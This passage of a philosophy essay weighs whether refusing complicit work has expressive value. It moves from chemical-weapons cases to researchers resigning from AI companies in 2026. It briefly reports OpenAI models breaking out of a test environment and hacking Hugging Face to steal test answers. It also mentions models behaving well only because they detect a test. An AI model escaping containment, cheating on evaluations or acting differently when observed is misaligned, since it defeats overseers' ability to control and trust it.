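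The bookkeeper's refusal is a harder test. If nobody ever learns of it, nobody can seek her out as an ally or take comfort from knowing that she exists. Adams could answer that people care about what others are really for or against, as well as about what they know of it. Suppose office colleagues pass round a cruel drawing of a man who is off sick. One woman hands it on untouched, while the others each add a detail, and the man never hears about it. Most of us, in his place, would still want her to have added nothing.

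The example shows that other people can have an interest in a refusal even when it is secret, but it doesn't help the bookkeeper much. Adding to the drawing would have been an insult in itself, whereas she would insult nobody by keeping a laboratory's accounts. The man also knows the woman and has to work with her, while the bookkeeper has no connection with the people the gas might harm. She could say that refusing confirms to her what she is against, since Adams accepted that people can declare their allegiance to themselves. But then she is the main person who benefits, as the critic suspected. Campaigners against the laboratory might also prefer an ally who took the job and could tell them where its money came from.

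### Hill on moral purity

Adams said that expression should not always come first, but he gave no general rule about how much harm people may allow for its sake. In *Moral purity and the lesser evil*, first published in 1983, Hill (2012) considered the closely related question of whether to do a lesser evil oneself to prevent someone else from doing a greater one. One of his examples was Harry Truman, who apparently believed that dropping the atomic bombs would wrong many innocent people but that far more would die if Japan refused to surrender.

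Garcia Gibson (2018), in *Two views on political lesser evil*, takes his names for the extreme positions from Hill. Purists think people should never do evil, even when it is the lesser evil. Pragmatists think that doing the lesser evil is always permissible and even required. As Garcia Gibson reports him, Hill took a position between the two. He rejected a concern for purity that holds whatever the stakes, because he thought a responsible person should do the lesser evil if it is likely enough to prevent a *substantially* greater one. When the difference is smaller, he thought people could reasonably refuse, and he gave four reasons:

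- People want to treat one another with respect, care and support. Doing evil to someone frustrates this desire, even if it prevents something worse.
- People want moral integrity, so that their actions express the values they hold.
- People need to know roughly what their duties are so that they can plan their lives. Anyone who always had to do the lesser evil would be like a police officer who is permanently on call.
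- Love and friendship require almost unconditional commitments. It would be chilling to hear a friend promise never to beat or kill you unless she found that it would prevent a more serious offence somewhere else.

The reason about integrity is the expressive one, and it also looks the most self-regarding, since it appeals to what the refuser wants for her own life. Hill can use it to explain why morality should leave room for refusals without telling refusers what to have in mind, so it need not conflict with Williams's view that people with integrity are not thinking about their integrity. Similarly, an employer might give people their evenings off because free time makes them happier. That is a good reason even though a father who spends his evening helping his daughter with her homework isn't doing it for his own happiness.

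On Hill's view, George may refuse the job if taking it would delay the research by only a few weeks, or would probably not delay it at all. He should take the job if doing so would almost certainly keep a far deadlier weapon from existing. Jim should shoot, since twenty deaths are a substantially greater evil than one.

### Garcia Gibson's objection

Garcia Gibson thinks that the reasons based on respect and integrity fail in every case. Someone who does a lesser evil fails to treat its victim with care, but she also protects the people who would have suffered the greater evil, and doing nothing would disrespect them. If she believes that every person's life matters, standing aside expresses her values less well than acting does. Similarly, Ruth's refusal would express her horror of helping to make nerve gas but not her wish that fewer people die from it.

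This is a fair challenge, but Garcia Gibson goes too far in claiming that there is no reason to think the victim of the lesser evil suffers the greater disrespect. An example he takes from the philosopher Terrance McConnell suggests one. Someone will torture A and B unless you torture C. McConnell argued that C would have a stronger complaint if you tortured her than A and B would if you did not, and Garcia Gibson agrees. He adds only that if you could save many more people, their complaint would be stronger than C's. That is close to Hill's threshold. Garcia Gibson would say that he is working out which evil is greater, rather than limiting the duty to do the lesser one, but in this case both approaches permit refusal to much the same extent.

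His objection about politics concerns Hill's other two reasons. He accepts that private people don't always have to do the lesser evil, because they need predictable duties and unconditional friendships. But politicians have volunteered to be on call. Their friends and relatives can no longer expect special treatment from them, and everyone knows that personal relationships suffer in such a career. In his view, politicians have fewer permissions than other people, and may not refuse a lesser evil for the sake of their own autonomy or their friendships.

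Blattberg's *Dirty Hands* quotes a similar complaint from Jean-Paul Sartre's play of the same name. Hoederer, a party leader, mocks a young man who is afraid to soil his hands and asks him, "Why did you join us?" George could answer that he hasn't joined anyone. He never took on a duty to restrain chemical warfare by whatever means were available, so he keeps the permission to refuse that Garcia Gibson denies to politicians. But that permission doesn't show that refusing is worth anything.

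Politicians also take on different commitments. A junior trade minister might halve her country's arms sales to a brutal government by staying in office and signing the remaining licences. If she resigns, her successor will approve every licence. Garcia Gibson's argument implies that she should stay, and often that would be right. But if people voted for her because she promised never to sign such a licence, they would have a claim on her refusal, and by keeping her word she would not merely be protecting her own purity. Garcia Gibson could include the broken promise among the evils of staying, but he would then be counting something the minister stands for.

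He also discusses how bias distorts such decisions. People tend to overestimate what they can achieve, and they are more likely to believe that a lesser evil will prevent a greater one if they would gain by doing it. George should bear this in mind, because he needs the salary and would like to believe that he could slow the research from inside. But people can also be biased about what counts as evil. Garcia Gibson imagines a politician who steals and has persuaded herself that punishing thieves is wrong. Likewise, a chemist who finds the work dull and the town depressing may persuade herself that the work is wrong.

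### Zheng's criticism

A refuser can have an excellent motive and harm nobody directly, and still turn the conversation towards herself. Zheng thinks this tends to happen when people dissociate themselves from an injustice. She compares two social media slogans. Men used #NotAllMen to answer women's complaints about sexism by pointing out that not every man behaves that way. Opponents of Donald Trump used #NotMyPresident after he won the American election in 2016, and protested in 275 cities that week.

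Zheng doesn't think the slogans are equally bad. Many of the men had done nothing to separate themselves from sexism, whereas many of the protesters condemned Trump sincerely and at some risk. She strongly supports the protesters' organised resistance. But she thinks both slogans encourage people to sort individuals into good and bad, and distract them from the institutions and habits that keep an injustice going. When a man interrupts a discussion of harassment to say he has never harassed anyone, people start to discuss him instead, even if he is telling the truth.

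Zheng's main historical example comes from Lily Geismer's research on liberal suburbs of Boston. In 1972 Massachusetts was the only state to vote against Richard Nixon, and a bumper sticker read "Don't blame me: I'm from Massachusetts". Suburban residents signed pledges not to discriminate by race when they sold or let their homes. But local zoning rules allowed only single-family houses on at least an acre of land, which few people of colour could afford, and residents vigorously opposed plans for cheaper housing. Zheng thinks dissociating themselves from bigots helped make such people complacent.

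The example shows that people can dissociate themselves from racism while leaving segregation in place. It is weaker evidence that dissociation made them complacent, because homeowners worried about property values would probably have fought the cheaper housing even if nobody had signed a pledge.

Zheng wants people to think less about blame and more about what the philosopher David Miller calls remedial responsibility, the responsibility for putting a harm right. People can have it without being at fault. In Zheng's view, everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares it, including the system's victims, though what each person should do depends on their position. Nobody can get rid of it by dissociating, however sincerely. She thinks people should use the resources and connections that membership in their groups gives them, rather than distance themselves from those groups. She allows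 that blame may matter more for especially powerful people or especially terrible acts.

Her criticism applies quite well to a refusal that becomes public. If a newspaper printed Ruth's letter, readers might argue about whether she was brave or priggish, and whether the chemists who stayed were villains, without asking who paid for the laboratory. Those chemists might feel judged, as the participants in Monin's experiments apparently did, and be less willing to work with Ruth. Zheng describes similar resentment among Trump voters who felt that liberals despised them.

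The best reply is that Ruth can refuse and also work with others. She could turn down the job and then campaign for international inspections. Refusals can also be collective, as in a strike, and Zheng herself calls organised direct action a highly effective way to change society. If reporters asked Ruth about her conscience, she could talk about the laboratory's budget instead.

But if Ruth also has to campaign, refusing the job was only part of what she owed. If she refused and then forgot about chemical weapons, she would have left most of it undone. Much of the value of refusing and campaigning together comes from what the campaign achieves, so the combination doesn't show that expression is worth much by itself.

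Sometimes people can't both refuse to take part and organize their colleagues. A chemist who works at the laboratory may be able to persuade thirty colleagues to demand outside inspection. If she resigns first, she will have to write to them as an outsider, and they will think she looks down on them. Zheng's argument gives her a good reason to stay, at least until the demand has succeeded or failed.

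### When the victims want the refuser to stay

The choice is hardest when the people a refuser wants to show solidarity with would rather have her help. For example, a nurse at a camp where a government holds refugees without trial might think the camp is wrong and want to resign in protest. The detainees might beg her to stay because she treats infections early and argues with the guards about food, and the previous nurse did neither.

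The nurse might say that she is resigning *for* the detainees. Adams's example of sending flowers to a sick friend, to show that one is for him, suggests why this is doubtful. If the friend says he dislikes flowers and would be grateful if somebody fed his cat, a visitor who brings flowers and ignores the cat is not for him in any way he would welcome. The nurse's resignation would be similar, but the detainees would lose far more. She would also resemble Williams's utilitarian, who let someone down for the sake of people in general. The detainees could reasonably wonder whether she cared about them or about being on their side.

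Respecting people doesn't always mean doing what they ask. The detainees may be mistaken. Perhaps they want her to stay because she posts their letters, but she has discovered that the commandant burns them. Or, if the government keeps the camp open for years by using her presence to persuade inspectors that it is humane, she may do more by leaving for future detainees, who can't yet ask her for anything. In both cases, though, she would be leaving because of what happens to the detainees if she stays, rather than because of what her resignation expresses.

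Sometimes the detainees are well informed and nobody else is affected. For example, guards might offer a shivering old man a second blanket if the nurse joins them in calling him by a degrading name, and he might tell her to go ahead. She might feel that she would honour him by refusing, and he might even thank her one day, if he came to value the fact that one person in the camp would not say it. But that night she would be honouring an idea of him while he went without the blanket. It is his dignity, and it is hard to see why her view of what it requires should count for more than his.

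The nurse doesn't have to stay forever just because the detainees want her to. She may want to leave because she is exhausted or can't bear locking the doors at night. These reasons are self-regarding but respectable, since nobody has to give up her whole life to make someone else's wrong less harmful. She should be honest about them, however, and not tell the detainees she is leaving for their sake.

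George can't ask the people whom the gas might kill, because nobody knows who they will be. Presumably they would want him to do whatever made the gas less likely to kill them, even if that meant taking the job. If his choice didn't affect that risk, most of them would probably not care much where he worked. Some might still prefer that he refused the job, as the man in the office would prefer that his colleague had left the drawing alone.

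## Refusing to work for AI companies

The older chemist's argument is familiar at the companies that build AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among several companies racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. They also want AI to take over designing its own successors, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. Some of their researchers fear that the result could kill everyone. A researcher who thinks of leaving can expect to hear that the race will go on without her and that someone less careful will take her place.

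### Three refusers and their reasons

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model is trained on vast quantities of data. He did this work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did, but that they were locked in a race because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

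Coxon ended by appealing to other researchers. CTech quotes him asking whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". This is the claim of replaceability, and he was asking his colleagues not to accept it as an excuse. He may have meant that people shouldn't help with something reckless even if it will happen without them. He may also have hoped that the race would slow down if enough of them stopped. A researcher could accept the point about recklessness without any hope of slowing the race.

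In interviews Coxon talked mostly about what he hoped would change. He told TIME, in an interview The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he wanted the leading companies at least to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement. He planned to help the public understand what was coming. He said he had left because progress was speeding up and was not under control. These reasons concern the technology, whereas Williams would look for reasons concerning Coxon's own record. Asked whether he regretted his earlier work, Coxon said "Definitely", but he did not present his resignation as a way of making up for it.

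Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. So he refused to take part in a wrong that he partly foresaw, whereas George knew what his laboratory was for.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. The reasons he gives in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) are almost entirely about outcomes. He thinks competition pushes every company to put too little effort into safety, and that just holding progress at its present pace could be a win. He is optimistic that people can build the technical means to do this, but thinks they lack the political will. He thinks they also lack legal cover, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves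 might be breaking antitrust law. He doubts the political will can appear while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

That would be a good reason to change jobs even for someone who saw nothing wrong with the old one. Benton comes closest to giving an expressive reason when he describes his former colleagues' dilemma. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. He does not say how far he shared this dilemma.

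Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, went further and asked others to leave. In October 2026 he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He confessed that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He asked his readers to reflect honestly on whether they wanted "to be part of an effort" that might be pushing humanity towards catastrophe.

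This is the most clearly expressive appeal of the three, because it is about what people want to be part of rather than what their leaving would achieve. But Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he had founded, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but it lacked time and people. He also argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough.

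A researcher could act on one of these appeals without the other. If she resigned and opened a bakery, she would no longer be part of the effort, but LawZero would be no better off. LawZero could also fill its posts with university researchers who had never worked for an AI company.

Bengio said that he was not judging people who stayed, and accepted that they had real reasons, such as access to far more information and resources than the public has. His headline is hard to reconcile with this. If people who prioritise safety should leave, readers will infer that those who stay have other priorities. Some of them probably do. But the headline presupposes that no one can prioritise safety and stay, when that depends on what a person can do there.

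### Those who stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon the same week, writing that "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his view that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" (The Washington Times, 2026).

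Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger, but neither resigned. So people who estimate the risk similarly can still disagree about whether to leave.

Both men also showed that employees can express opposition without resigning. Adams worried that people who hide their opposition may lose it, but both men published theirs. Anderson and Pildes would ask whether their conduct fits their words. Hubinger's fits reasonably well, because his job is to find out how AI systems go wrong. Benton, whom he used to manage, points out that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade and started long before there was money in them.

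In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies (1,324 according to Willison, 2026) took a milder public position. They signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. A policy specialist who had talked to many of them said that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026).

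akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserves the list as it stood on the day of publication, with 1,134 signatures, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Coxon, who resigned six weeks later, had signed, as had Hubinger and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Seventy people added comments, and several explained why they thought one company or one person could not do much alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that once people in every company, and in both China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down, they could coordinate.

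Klingner's comment explains how a signature can be useful even though it takes little sacrifice. Suppose the staff of two companies would both accept a slowdown, but each group thinks the other would refuse, so neither proposes one. A list of names can correct that mistake, and it does so better as more people sign. But a signature is weak evidence of any one person's conviction. Amodei gave up much less by signing than he would have by stopping, and 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous.

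Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, the kind of work that Coxon gave up, also signed. He wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities might be dangerous. His position is consistent, because someone can want a way to slow AI down and still help build it. But Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who manages operations staff at the same company, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do", especially without international governance. Someone who believes that needs a fuller explanation for staying than Joseph does.

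The best explanation for working at an AI company is that it may help reduce the danger. Some people join because they think superintelligence could destroy humanity. They can test safety methods on the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, and develop practices that governments could later impose on everyone. They may agree that a sensible world would not let any company build superintelligence with our present understanding, but it does not follow that the most careful company should stop while the others carry on, or that careful people should not work for it. An employee may also do more good than harm at a company that is harmful overall.

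This argument is sound within limits, but almost anyone could use it as an excuse. An employee usually strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so if she thinks the company is harmful, she needs a specific reason to believe that her own job is an exception. She is also badly placed to judge, because her salary, her shares and most of her friendships may depend on her staying. Bengio described believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, even though he was a university professor rather than an employee with shares in the company.

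### Is the work wrong?

Williams could assume that George had good reason to hate chemical warfare, but much of the dispute over AI is about whether the work is wrong. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed the July statement although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta signed although he thought the most likely outcomes were good. Unlike nerve gas, AI may also bring benefits such as cures for diseases.

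*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no ties to a company. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. But Hubinger's example shows that a survey of predictions cannot settle whether it is wrong to work for an AI company.

A 10% risk can make an action wrong even if it will probably turn out well. Someone who puts one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged him even if it doesn't fire. If Hubinger's estimate is right, the companies are together taking a 10% risk with about eight billion people, hardly any of whom have agreed to it.

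An employee of a careful company might answer that someone will fire the gun anyway. Suppose she takes the revolver from a man who would have loaded two bullets, and she can't avoid firing it. The stranger is safer because of her, which could justify what she does, just as saving nineteen people could justify Jim. But if she instead stands beside the man with a gun of her own, the stranger is in more danger than before. People who think a careful company makes AI safer believe they are in the first position, while critics of the race think every new competitor adds to the danger, as the second gun does.

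The expressive reason cannot settle this disagreement. A refusal can show what a person opposes even if she is wrong to oppose it, but on Adams's view it is good only if it is a way of being against something bad. If Coxon was mistaken about the companies, his resignation still expressed opposition to gambling with other people's lives, which is worth opposing. But it would have been aimed at the wrong people, and his colleagues could fairly have complained. So a refuser has to argue that the work is wrong before she can claim any credit for opposing it.

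She should also consider what the particular job involves. Pretraining makes models more capable, so someone who thinks the race is wrong has a fairly direct objection to working on it. Safety research is more like the job developing an antidote to nerve gas, though the comparison is imperfect, because research that makes a model behave better may also make it easier to sell. The same company can offer both George's job and the antidote job, and if a chemist refused both without asking how they differed, we would wonder what she was refusing to take part in.

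### What people made of the resignations

Coxon did a good deal to make his reason recognisable. He stated it plainly, he had seen the work from the inside, and he gave up his Anthropic shares. Employees must stay for six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and he left after four. As Axios noted, researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had presumably kept their shares. However, Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, so a reader who thought that talk of danger was a way of raising the companies' valuations could point out that he might still profit from it.

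The resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, in February 2026 had been harder to interpret. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), his note referred to the poets Rilke and William Stafford and warned of danger from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises". People could tell that he was troubled but had to guess at much of the reason, and many commentators guessed that the company had compromised on safety.

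Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026), which he could hardly have planned on. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that people had been saying much the same thing for years. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks that recent events had made the public ready to listen. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test, and AI had solved some famous mathematical problems. Earlier warnings had mostly gone unnoticed outside the field, and a researcher thinking of resigning today should expect her own warning to go unnoticed too.

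Gizmodo was baffled by the reaction because Coxon had revealed no secrets, as he himself acknowledged. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Coxon's main contribution was to act on that belief and so, in Anderson and Pildes's terms, to express a fear that his employers had professed.

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, by contrast, called his intervention "sanctimonious doomer posting". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes accounts on X that accused former employees and others of taking part in a paid influence campaign. Some claimed that the campaign was meant to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. In reply to such theories, Alexander points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they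 had companies. This is a good argument against the idea of a corporate plot, but it can't establish any particular person's motive.

Forlini complained that Coxon had not told people what to do. This is slightly unfair, because Coxon did suggest an agreement among the companies and, if necessary, a temporary ban on making models more capable. But many people did come away frightened and with nothing obvious to do about it. Zheng's worry about dissociation applies here, since it is easier to argue about whether one young man is brave or sanctimonious than about how to verify that a company has slowed down.

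### An engineer who declines quietly

Suppose a recruiter offers Owen, a software engineer, a job maintaining the computer systems an AI company uses to train its models. Owen thinks the AI race is reckless. Dozens of other engineers could do the job equally well. He writes back that he isn't looking to move, takes a similar job at a logistics firm, and tells nobody why.

The futility claim is almost certainly true of Owen. He may be even more replaceable than George, because a company that can't hire him may give more of his tasks to its own AI. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing most of the new code in its software, and Joseph's comment on the July statement mentions models implementing infrastructure and optimising code.

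But his refusal harms hardly anyone. He has another job, so his family does not suffer for his scruples as George's would. If his replacement is no more reckless than he would have been, the people AI might kill are in no more danger. If no one else is harmed, the clean-hands charge is only that his gesture is pointless and perhaps a little vain.

He can easily answer the suspicion that he refused out of vanity. He told nobody, and if he would take the job once the companies had agreed to a slowdown that outsiders could check, he objects to the race and not to the thought of himself in it. The expressive reason also gives him some answer to the charge that refusing is futile. He is against gambling with people's lives, and declining to help is one way of being against it, even if nothing else changes.

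That reason is weak, however. Owen's stronger reason not to take the job is that he would be contributing to something he thinks is wrong. If the company had offered him a job in its canteen instead, only the expressive reason would be left, and a modest rise in pay might reasonably outweigh it.

Owen, too, could do more than decline the job. He could at least have told the recruiter his true reason in one more sentence, and a company that hears the same reason from fifty engineers might learn something from it. He could also spend some of his spare time supporting campaigns for outside inspection. If he thinks there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone he knows, and all he ever does about it is decline a job, it is fair to ask how strongly he opposes it.

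### A senior researcher who resigns in public

Frances has run the training of large models at an AI company for five years. She comes to think the company is gambling with people's lives. She resigns, publishes her reasons, and gives up shares that would have vested the following spring. The company promotes her deputy, and its next model comes out on schedule.

Frances can dissociate herself in a way that Owen can't, because she belongs to the company. Others who know her work, such as legislators, may also take her willingness to train the company's models as evidence that it is fairly careful. If she no longer believes that it is, her presence lends the company a respectability that she thinks it doesn't deserve. Leaving would resemble Anscombe's refusal to join in honouring Truman.

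This gives Frances a better answer to the clean-hands charge than Owen has. Her reason concerns the people her presence might mislead, as well as those who might die. It would be a good reason even if the legislator took no notice, because she would still have stopped vouching for something she no longer believes in.

Frances could try to correct the impression without leaving, as Hubinger did, but resigning would express her view much better than a statement, because she objects to her own work. Hubinger studies how models go wrong, so his work addresses the danger he warns about. If Frances warned about the danger and then started the next training run, her words would be accurate, but people would reasonably wonder whether she meant them.

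Frances's refusal might also do more harm than Owen's. Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. If so, when a company's most worried leaders resign, less worried people will make its decisions. Before she leaves, Frances should ask whether she has ever changed a decision that mattered. If she recently persuaded the company to delay a dangerous model by three months, and could probably do it again, her leaving might put people at greater risk, and the expressive reason would not excuse her. If she has objected to every release for five years, and the company has thanked her and gone ahead each time, she has mostly imagined her influence.

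Resigning does not clear her of blame for the models she has already trained. By McGary's rule about profit, she would not even have fully dissociated herself if she kept the shares that vested over the previous four years. Giving the shares to an organisation that inspects AI companies would make her refusal more convincing and help the people her refusal is about. Coxon's shares in OpenAI raise the same question on a smaller scale.

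Publicity also gives Frances a chance for self-indulgence that Owen never had. If she cares more about how many people have read her letter than about the next model, Williams's criticism applies to her. That would spoil her motive, but it would not make her resignation a mistake. She can guard against it by doing dull, useful work next, such as helping to draft rules for inspections.

### A safety researcher who would leave a gap

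Karl works on the safety team at the same company. He is unusually good at telling when a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test. He shares Frances's opinion of the race and wants to stop taking part in it.

The futility claim is false of Karl, because his leaving would change something. But the change would probably be for the worse, which counts against his refusal. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that he finds four serious faults a year that his colleagues would miss. If he leaves, the company takes six months to replace him, and his successor finds two a year. Over two years, the company would find three such faults instead of eight.

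If Karl leaves to write novels, five faults go unnoticed, and the people who might suffer from them are the people he says he is leaving for. This is close to the point where Adams thought a symbolic act loses its expressive value. Karl resembles the nurse who wants to resign from the camp while the detainees beg her to stay. He can't ask everyone who might be at risk, but it is hard to imagine many of them preferring that he stay away from the company and leave the faults in its models. The expressive reason does not answer the clean-hands charge here, and if he gives no other reason for leaving, the charge is largely right.

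Karl might also leave because he could do more good elsewhere. Suppose he could move to an outside evaluator, as Benton did, and find six faults over the same two years that nobody else would have found. With the three that his successor finds, that makes nine, compared with eight if he stays. But if companies fixed all the faults their own staff reported and only half of those outsiders reported, just six would be fixed, and he should stay. Real researchers can't count their results this neatly, and the sum leaves out Benton's hope that independent checks would change every company's incentives. Either way, Karl would decide by comparing what he could do in each place. His move might also express his opposition to the race, but he wouldn't need that reason to justify it.

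The comparison changes if the company ignores him. It might publish his reports to reassure regulators and release the models anyway, without fixing their faults. He would then be protecting nobody, and the company would be using his name to deceive the people he meant to protect. He would have Frances's reason to leave as well as his own, and very little would be lost if he left.

Until then, Karl can refuse particular tasks without resigning. If a manager asked him to sign a safety report that he thought misleading, he could refuse, say why, and go back to testing the model. He could also turn down a project meant only to make the next model more capable. Such a refusal may be the less damaging substitute that Nozick advised people to look for. It would show what Karl is against at least as clearly as a resignation, because his colleagues would see exactly which act he would not do. If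 the company dismissed him for it, the company would be more responsible than he would for the gap in its safety team.
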